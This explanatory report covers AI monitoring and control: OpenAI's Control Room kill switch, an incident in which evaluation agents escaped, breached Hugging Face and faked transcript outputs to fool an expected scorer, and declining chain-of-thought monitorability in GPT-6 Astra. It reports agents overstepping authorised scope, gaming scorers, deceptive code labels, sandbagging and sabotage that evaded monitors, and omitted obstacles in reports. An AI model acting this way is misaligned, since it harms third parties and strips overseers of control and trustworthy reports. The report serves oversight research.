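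A more reliable place to enforce monitoring is the inference engine, the software that runs the model and generates its tokens. An agent cannot decide on its next action without new tokens, so whoever controls the inference engine can stop it. OpenAI uses this approach in Control Room, a system that it announced on 9 November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests an ID from Control Room. If the job involves agents, it must have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
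2. Each time the job needs output from the model, it sends its ID to the inference engine, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
3. If a monitor decides to stop the job, it sends the ID to Control Room, which records the job as terminated.
4. The inference engine refuses the job's later requests, so the model produces no more output for it.

The last step takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that Control Room doesn't have to handle every request. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. It put the control in the inference engine rather than the research code because the engine has fewer and more uniform paths to protect, while many teams write the research code and change it frequently.

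Control Room also fails closed, so if it stops working, the inference engine denies all requests. An attacker or a faulty agent therefore can't escape control by crashing it. But a fault in Control Room can halt all the research that depends on it. An AI laboratory can tolerate such a halt more easily than an emergency department, which would need a way to treat patients without the model before it adopted a similar rule.

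Stopping the model may not stop programs the agent has already launched, such as one that copies files, so responders also have to shut down those programs and revoke the agent's credentials. Control Room can act only on jobs that go through it, so OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Raj lists research workloads, such as training experiments and evaluations, but does not explicitly include employees' everyday Codex sessions.

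OpenAI's September guidelines for training recommend write-once storage, where nobody can alter a saved transcript, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This protects the records from an agent that tries to hide its actions and from an employee who edits a file by mistake.

A bank could apply the same principles without building anything like Control Room. It could run the monitor under an account that the agent's credentials can't open, and have the server refuse the agent's requests whenever the monitor stops responding. It could also compare the session count on its bill with the count in the monitor's log. If the bill shows 12,000 sessions and the log shows only 11,700, 300 sessions ran without monitoring, and the bank can find out where.

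### OpenAI's word and other developers' systems

Nearly all the evidence about how well these systems work comes from OpenAI, including the number of sessions reviewed in March, the coverage figures, the replay of July's breach and the timing of the September alert. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but Diario TI notes that the company did not publish detection rates. OpenAI said that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two other versions of GPT-5.6. Part of that advantage came from instructions that OpenAI had optimised for Sol.

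OpenAI also decides which incidents to disclose. In September it published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour under a voluntary scheme described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Outsiders can use these reports to examine individual failures, but not to work out how often failures occur or how many the monitors miss. OpenAI cautions that its internal traffic reflects the way its researchers work, so the findings may not apply elsewhere.

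Outside testing has been limited so far. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, tested an earlier version of the internal monitoring and found gaps that let some agent activity escape review. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these gaps.

More independent evidence may follow. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, METR, will examine the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and another, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that secretly worked against its developers.

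*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

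Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each described comparable systems, in which activation probes screen traffic and pass suspicious cases to a language model, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. Anthropic's probes examine prompts and answers for signs of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse. They did well against people trying to evade them. Google DeepMind's probes examine only prompts, for signs of cyberattacks, and known evasion techniques still succeeded more than 1% of the time.

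Both systems are designed to detect users who misuse a model, so the results don't show how well probes would detect an agent that misbehaves on its own. Users can change their prompts to get past a probe, but they can't change the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning changes those parameters, so it might produce a model whose activations no longer trigger the probe.

In August, Anthropic said it was adding real-time monitoring and intervention to its agent evaluations. Meta runs its Muse agent in a separate virtual machine, controls the agent's internet access through another system called Sentinel, and keeps an audit trail of its actions. Like Control Room, Sentinel enforces a limit from outside the agent and works even if the agent's trace is misleading.

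## What outside investigators learned from the Hugging Face transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers read the agents' original reasoning traces. The case is a rare chance to see what traces add when investigators already have a record of the agents' actions.

### The breach

In the ExploitGym test, a model must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most of the dates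 below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date (July 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI starts the test runs |
| 8 | Agents reach outside websites and set up the message board |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 to 13 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
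| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents may be responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |

The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one of these processes to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Unnamed people cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks. Agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, although the company says its customers' data was unaffected. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity, and OpenAI stopped all training and use of it on 25 July.

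Diario TI reports that OpenAI's misconduct monitors were not running on these evaluations. The company had concentrated them on its employees' coding work. In OpenAI's later replay, the expanded monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, but nobody outside the company has published a check of this reconstruction. It is also unclear which moment counts as the escape. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's servers first leaked internal data, and a separate escape began on the night of 9 July.

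An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On-call staff let the evaluation continue after the warning of 27 June. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared system. OpenAI fixed the weakness that had allowed this and resumed testing two days later. It has since conceded that some of these signals could have led to a faster response, Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

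### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined them as a contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published a joint report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

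The researchers relied mainly on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's run, including its trace, the commands it gave its tools and the results. OpenAI told the researchers that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction.

OpenAI supplied the transcripts in stages. On the first visit, planned as the only one, it gave the researchers about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check showed that this selection covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. To test whether the set was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that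 had written them. They traced 93 to the exact action and thought six more came from agents in the set.

The larger set of transcripts changed the findings. The researchers didn't learn until their third visit that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts. If they had stopped after two days, as planned, their report would have missed the faking.

### Why the agents attacked

The traces support a different account of what the agents wanted, and of whether they thought they were cheating, from the one given in late July. The accepted explanation then was that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have considered this cheating.

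To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must submit a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of the break-in. Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within four hours, agents had a method for working out the flag without breaking in, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the joint report.

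The agents could have submitted the flag and stopped there. But agents had read the published ExploitGym paper and assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. Hundreds of agents attacked a company largely to learn how to fool the scorer they expected.

Hugging Face's logs could not have shown why an agent opened a private dataset of earlier test runs, because the record is the same whether the agent wanted an answer or a clue about the scoring. To distinguish these motives, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, label the reasons given in the traces of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model could assign more than one reason to an agent.

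| Reason found in the trace | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely, and they note that the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI's report, published the same day, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The motive matters because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that is trying to defeat an imaginary check, whereas removing the impossible tasks would take away its reason to cheat.

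The traces also show that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched 10 to 30 transcripts for any agent that had concluded the attack was part of the test and found none.

A few agents held back, which a victim's logs can't show because there is no action to record. One decided that the activity was malicious and didn't take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. But none told a person, and across all the transcripts the investigators found between three and six cases of an agent considering it.

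The case for trusting the agents' stated reasons is stronger here than in multiple-choice hint tests, where models often fail to mention what changed their answers. The agents worked for days on plans with many steps, which is the kind of task where a model most needs to write its reasoning down. Their behaviour also fits what they wrote. Some agents risked failing their tasks by ending their own runs to send the others information about the scorer.

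The investigators' negative findings deserve less confidence. They found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to deceive people, but an agent might deceive someone without writing about it first. The clearest example of deception came from an agent's actions, when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as temporary diagnostics.

### Faked commands and honest traces

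Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, many tried to alter the record. They developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain results faked this way. In one, the agent seems to run a command that should pause and then print "REAL", but the output "SPOOFTEST" appears immediately.

All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators could not rule out subtler ones, which would be designed to be harder to spot.

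In these transcripts, the trace was more accurate than the record of the action, though monitors usually treat actions as the firmer evidence. The record was false, but the agent went on to write in its trace that the fake had worked. A dedicated search found no agent planning to manipulate its own trace to fool the scorer. The investigators aren't sure why, but they suggest that because OpenAI tries not to train on traces, the agents may have learned that scorers don't look at them. If so, this is a practical benefit of not training on traces.

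The reliability of a record also depended on where it was stored. Agents edited the logs inside their own containers, but OpenAI kept the transcripts through a separate mechanism that these edits didn't affect. The message board was less secure. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed much, but could not rule it out.

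### What remained uncertain

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Reading a 5-million-token transcript would take a person more than 200 hours, so the investigators had Sol do most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves. Sol left a large amount of data out of one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and its account of the malicious code change did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive.

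Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators never caught it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. In a post collected by The Code, one of them wrote that the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage and had reached "a pretty good aggregate understanding" of the reasoning on some important topics. The investigator also predicted that such work would get harder.

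The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They gave only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the rest in the time available. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw a clock, and tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were mostly good but left the order of some events uncertain. Three agents seem to have faked a command before the agent whose method spread, and the investigators could not tell whether the others had ignored these earlier discoveries or the estimated times were wrong. They also did not learn why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

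The investigators could not rerun the case either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model. Nobody could test how it would have behaved with a solvable task or a different instruction.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded some questions, so the researchers did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were adequate or what else the agents had attacked. METR thinks a full investigation should cover the causes in training and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

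OpenAI investigated training by searching the traces of millions of earlier runs, and found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the research model. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. This is probably the most useful finding for preventing a repeat, but outsiders have only OpenAI's account of it. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes the company's report for quoting essentially none of the models' reasoning, unlike METR's report.

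### The price of letting outsiders in

Developers have a commercial reason to protect reasoning traces. A rival that collects enough of them can train its own model to imitate the reasoning, avoiding much of the expensive trial and error that produced it. OpenAI limits reuse of its encrypted reasoning partly to prevent this.

That reason applies much less to three researchers reading at OpenAI's offices than to publication. Wijk and colleagues could read everything they were given, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the traces in the public report, citing intellectual property. Their private version had more than 100. The rest became paraphrases, some marked as uncertain. Thirty short quotations would be almost useless for training a rival model, so OpenAI was probably also worried that they might reveal its methods. It removed details of how it had trained and used the research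 model, and the size of the agents' budgets. The investigators say that, apart from the omissions they point out, the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions.

The researchers could read the transcripts only on site, and they finished their drafts elsewhere. By then they could no longer confirm whether one agent that seemed ready to sacrifice its own run had done so. They had also lost track of which agent wrote another quotation.

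Investigators also need a model whose safeguards don't block analysis of the evidence. Business Standard reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model for its analysis after the safety guardrails on proprietary models blocked its requests. METR's team also ran into OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, until the company gave them a version of Sol without the filters. The team called this access crucial.

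The deeper problem is that access was voluntary. The investigators write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected their judgment calls on drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to be given, by law if necessary, the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, has. Investigators would then not need to stay on good terms with the company, but a legal right of access is of little use if the company has not kept the records.

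Outside testing also helped OpenAI by exposing flaws in its internal monitoring. METR and Redwood Research tested the earlier version and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic the monitor should have read between May and July may have escaped review, Diario TI reports. In March, OpenAI had put coverage above 99.9%. An agent could also postpone its review indefinitely by continuing to act instead of handing control back to the user. METR first wrote that OpenAI had fixed all the flaws, but corrected its notice on 29 October because one repair was still under way.

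OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors are a first step towards the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Their usefulness for an inquiry like July's depends largely on whether the assessors can choose which transcripts to read. On the first visit, OpenAI chose the transcripts, and most of the relevant activity was missing from them.

### Which records to keep

No single record was enough to explain the breach.

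| Record | What it established | What was missing or unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | Why agents joined, and that many knew it was out of scope | Most arrived only for the third visit |
| Tool calls and their results | Which agent did what | Agents had faked results in at least 96 transcripts |
| Model version and settings | Which models took part, and with which safeguards off | The investigators could not run the main model |
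| Timestamps | The order of discoveries | No times for individual actions |
| Independent system logs | That OpenAI's agents were the attackers | The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure data |

The events in the last row happened first. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its records. The two companies could connect the attack to OpenAI without reading any traces, but they needed the traces to find out what the agents were trying to do.

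The entry for the model has to include its instructions and safeguards as well as its name, because an investigator who knew only the name could easily test the wrong system. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service.

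A hospital or bank can keep most of these records itself. With a closed model, it relies on the developer for the trace, so it should settle before any accident how long the developer will store the trace and who may read it. Storing it for a few days is not enough. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when a log that kept only the last week would already have lost the first two of the attack's three days. The first note OpenAI found from one agent to others dated from 12 May, ten weeks earlier.

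## GPT-6 Astra and traces that reveal less

Stored traces help an investigator only if models keep writing down what they are doing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly did. Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its traces reveal less than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A word the model must not write

Controllability is how well a model can alter its own trace when instructed to. Researchers measure it by giving the model an ordinary exam question and one harmless instruction about its reasoning, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its trace. If the word appears, the model fails, even if its answer is right. A model that obeys in 12 of 200 traces scores 6%.

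OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, describes more than 13,000 tasks of this kind. Other instructions require lowercase letters only, or a given word at the end of every sentence. OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and current frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a top score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was a year old by then, so OpenAI may not have counted it as current.

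The models usually understood their instructions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote in its trace that it had already used the word, then used it four more times. The same models followed between 37.8% and 69.3% of comparable instructions about their final answers, so they mainly had difficulty controlling the trace.

OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't keep one harmless word out of its trace would probably also struggle to keep out a plan to cheat. It also looked good that scores fell when models reasoned for longer and that one small model's score dropped more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. But larger models scored somewhat higher, and telling a model it was being monitored raised its score slightly.

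OpenAI acknowledged that the test is only a proxy. A better test would check whether models that really pursue harmful aims can disguise them. OpenAI also didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It called the test an early warning and promised to publish the results in its system cards.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a worrying increase. In traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed the instruction 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Length matters because short traces are easier to control and Astra tends to write short ones. The March scores are not for this range of lengths, so they can't be compared directly with the 60.9%.

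Astra's lead held across three sets of exam questions and eight kinds of instruction. In one example, the models had to solve a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters throughout the trace. All three gave the right answer, but only Astra followed the instruction, alternating letters from the first word and through the calculation. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing the instruction before breaking it, and Sol also broke it.

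In another example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which was political trivia. Its trace described a sunlit desk, and its answer was still correct. Recalling a name takes almost no reasoning, so the example shows that Astra didn't need its trace for this question, not that it can hide a long calculation.

Controllability measures what a model can do on request, but a model that can disguise its trace may never do so unprompted. So OpenAI also ran the monitorability tests by Guan and colleagues, whose main score combines a monitor's recall with the share of harmless cases it does not flag. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and did not instruct Astra to hide anything.

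| What the monitor could see | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Trace only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Trace, actions and answers | Lower at most lengths |

Monitors that could read the traces still did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Most of Astra's decline comes from short traces that leave out the evidence, some of them empty or nearly empty. Astra scored lower in almost every test at the medium reasoning setting, but longer reasoning recovered most of the loss.

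It did not reverse the loss in the medical test where the prompt includes the patient's guess at the diagnosis. The guess changed Astra's answers, but the trace gave what looked like an independent medical argument. Astra's final answers did acknowledge the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Astra is therefore a little better than Sol for a doctor who sees only the answer, but worse for a monitor that reads only the trace.

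Some of Astra's other gains in the middle row of the table are less welcome. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. OpenAI did not think Astra had tried any less hard to hide them.

When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. It also sometimes managed to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems without triggering the highest-level alert. A more sensitive monitor, built for that test and given the full record, caught nearly every attempt.

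OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires, so the danger lies mainly in harmful acts that need little written reasoning. The range of such acts is growing, because Astra can do far more without a reasoning trace than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete without one may have grown about tenfold. As this ability grows, the argument from necessity, that a model must write down any complicated plan, applies to fewer plans.

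OpenAI is still investigating the cause. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what happened to the small model in March. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the traces, so Astra's case seems to differ from the 2025 experiment in which a model learned from penalties to hide its cheating.

In November, a team led by OpenAI's chief scientist reported more general causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026). The team found that models do more without a trace when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can raise controllability. The team calls controllability and how much models do without a trace imperfect proxies for monitorability,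 but it expects traces to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. If so, leaving traces ungraded is still sensible but won't be enough to keep them informative.

The decline continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, says in a safety summary quoted by thezvi that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of evaluation awareness. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

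Thezvi concludes that trace monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters. That goes further than the results, which concern only some tests. Thezvi also accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they have access to actions as well as traces.

### A monitor that did worse with traces

Giving a monitor more evidence can also make it perform worse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had GPT-6.2 Astra monitor records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions and 51% when it was also given the full traces, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), which cites OpenAI's system card. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, adding the traces improved monitoring.

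| Monitor | Model it monitored | Missed, actions only | Missed, actions and traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025) | An OpenAI model related to o1 | 40% | 5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 19% | 51% |

The card does not give the number of records behind the second row. If the monitor judged the same violations both times, there were at least 37, because no smaller number gives both 19% and 51% after rounding. With 37, the monitor would have missed 7 the first time and 19 the second. If those 37 were separate situations, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. If the institute instead repeated a few scenarios many times, the result could depend on the peculiarities of those few.

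The card also gives no reason for the monitor's worse performance. One possibility is that the justifications in the traces led the monitor to classify violations as acceptable. An action that looks like a violation in a log may look reasonable after several paragraphs about why the task required it. The 2025 agent often stated outright that it was cheating, which made the cheating easy to detect. Astra's traces are shorter and, at least in the medical test, sometimes justify a decision without mentioning what prompted it.

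The institute points to correlated failures, where models from the same family may have the same blind spots. But the same monitor did both halves of the comparison, so a shared blind spot for certain actions can't explain the difference between them. Any effect of the shared family would have to come through the traces, for instance if GPT-6.2 Astra rates arguments as more credible when they resemble its own. The institute could have checked this with another company's model, but OpenAI had asked it to temporarily process the full traces with OpenAI models only. The institute says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

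A third possibility is that the traces made the monitor more lenient in general. If so, it would also have raised fewer false alarms, and lowering the threshold for flagging might catch the violations it missed. The two miss rates alone are not enough to tell whether this happened.

Until someone finds the cause, the result is a good reason to test a monitor both with and without traces, but not a good reason to stop using them. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, monitors given the traces did better on average than monitors given only actions. Exame also mentions research presented at the machine learning conference ICML in which traces revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

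A cautious operator could run the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once on the actions and traces, and investigate whatever either run flags. In the institute's simulation, the two runs together would have missed at most 19% of the violations, and fewer if the traces exposed any that the action log did not. The monitor would have to read every session twice and would raise more false alarms, up to the sum of those from the two runs.

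### Models that suspect a test

All these results come from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. In a November study, OpenAI counted how often six of its models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. According to Exame, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real Codex sessions studied.

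These figures count suspicions that appear in the text. A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so as traces become less informative, the count may fall even if models still recognise tests. A written suspicion also does not prove that the model changed its behaviour because of it.

Astra wrote down such suspicions more often than the models before it. Apollo Research, which had three days to test a near-final version, found them in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo warned that, with so much awareness and so little time for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

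In what appears to be the same November study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This differs from what one might expect, which is that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Part of the gap may come from what a model thinks a test is for. For example, it might treat an obstacle in a test as a puzzle and try to get around it, but respect a real restriction. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so such tests can help a developer compare two models even if they misestimate how often each one respects warnings.

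Suspecting a simulation during real work is a separate risk, because an agent that decides a company's database is a mock-up may see no harm in deleting it. The institute notes in the card for Astra that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their task. A monitor should therefore flag an agent that writes during a real job that its environment is simulated.

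### Half as many flags

OpenAI's main reply to concerns about Astra's traces is that the model behaves better. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, admits that monitorability fell and says that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The flags come from a simulation like the one Williams and colleagues used for ChatGPT. This one was based on 54,218 past Codex tasks from inside the company, and another model imitated the tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 and Sol received 73. Neither received any at severity 4, the highest level. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

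The difference is too large to be chance, and evaluation awareness doesn't easily explain it. Astra did write about being tested more often than Sol, in 9.6% of the simulated sessions compared with 2.8%. But when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had written about being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

The comparison is weak because OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the models' traces, and Astra's traces reveal less. Ignoring false alarms, the two models would have misbehaved equally often if the monitor's recall for Astra was 47% of its recall for Sol (34 divided by 73). Suppose the monitor caught 95% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, as GPT-4o did with the cheating agent in 2025, and 49% of Astra's, as in the institute's simulation with traces. Sol's 73 flags would then represent about 77 real cases, and Astra's 34 would represent about 69.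 Those recall figures come from other monitors and tests, so this is not an estimate of what happened, but it shows that a plausible loss of recall could account for nearly all of the improvement.

The pattern of the flags is some evidence against that explanation. If the monitor had become half as good at reading Astra's traces, it should have raised about half as many minor flags too. But minor flags fell by only 30%, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, and flags for searching for credentials became more common. So some of the improvement is probably real, unless Astra's traces reveal least about its most serious misbehaviour.

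In cybersecurity tests by Britain's AISI, models cheated without being prompted and often didn't mention it in their traces, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI could count these cases because its monitor also read the models' actions.

The better evidence about Astra's conduct comes from tests of what the model did. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports the figures below. The first two rows are for the highest reasoning setting. The last row comes from AISI's simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests, where a supply-chain attack means planting malicious code in software that other people use.

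| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a safety check that had denied a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused unintended harm in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model can't have been trained on those specific tests. Their results support the claim that Astra respects limits better in ordinary work. But AISI summarises the result in the last row by saying that Astra attacks more frequently than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra misbehaved much less when instructions were clear. In the runs described in OpenAI's card, it misbehaved in 60 of 499 when the instructions did not mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled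 it out.

Astra often considered the limits of its task in its trace before it broke them, so a monitor reading those traces could have found warning signs. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated. AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected Astra's behaviour, and says the results would be much weaker evidence about real use if Astra attacked only targets it had correctly recognised as fake.

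Which of the two models a company should choose depends on the work. An office assistant based on Astra is probably safer than one based on Sol, but the same can't be said of an agent that runs security tests. The count of flags alone would not have shown this difference, because it covered only one kind of work and relied on a monitor whose recall for each model OpenAI did not report with the count.

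### Retesting the monitor with every model

A monitor's recall depends on both the monitor and the model it watches. The 95% recall reported for GPT-4o in 2025 was measured while it monitored one particular agent, and its recall on Astra is unknown until someone measures it. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own safety evidence, which may be enough for one generation of models but not for the next.

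Old transcripts won't work for this because they contain the old model's traces and habits. A bank about to switch its coding agent to a new version has to produce new ones. It can run the new version on a copy of its systems, instruct it in some sessions to do something forbidden, and remove that instruction from the transcript before the monitor reads it. OpenAI tests its own monitors this way. Instructed misbehaviour may look different from spontaneous misbehaviour, so the bank should add any real incidents it has. It should also base the sessions on real work so that they look less like tests to the model.

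The monitor then reads every session twice, once with the traces and once without, and the bank records the recall and false positive rate each time. If the bank can get only summaries of a closed model's traces, it tests with those. To have a good chance of noticing a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, the bank needs about 200 sessions with a real problem for each version, plus a larger number of harmless ones to measure false alarms.

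The bank should decide how to respond to a bad result before it sees one, because by then employees will want the new model and someone will have announced a launch date. The limits below are invented, and a bank would choose its own based on what the agent can damage.

| Result for the new version | Decision made in advance |
|---|---|
| Recall of 90% or more | Switch to the new version |
| Recall between 75% and 90% | Switch, but a person approves every action that is hard to reverse |
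| Recall below 75% | Keep the old version, or let the new one read files but not change them |
| Recall is lower with traces than without | Run the monitor both ways and investigate flags from either |

If the model is closed, the bank can keep the old version only until the developer withdraws it, as OpenAI is doing with o3. The bank therefore needs a plan for running the new version with fewer permissions.

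OpenAI made a similar commitment in the card for GPT-6 Astra. The company said it would not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it didn't say where the limit is. Ten weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which evades trace monitoring better in some tests, and outsiders cannot tell how close that comes to the limit. A published threshold, such as a minimum recall in a named test, would let them check.

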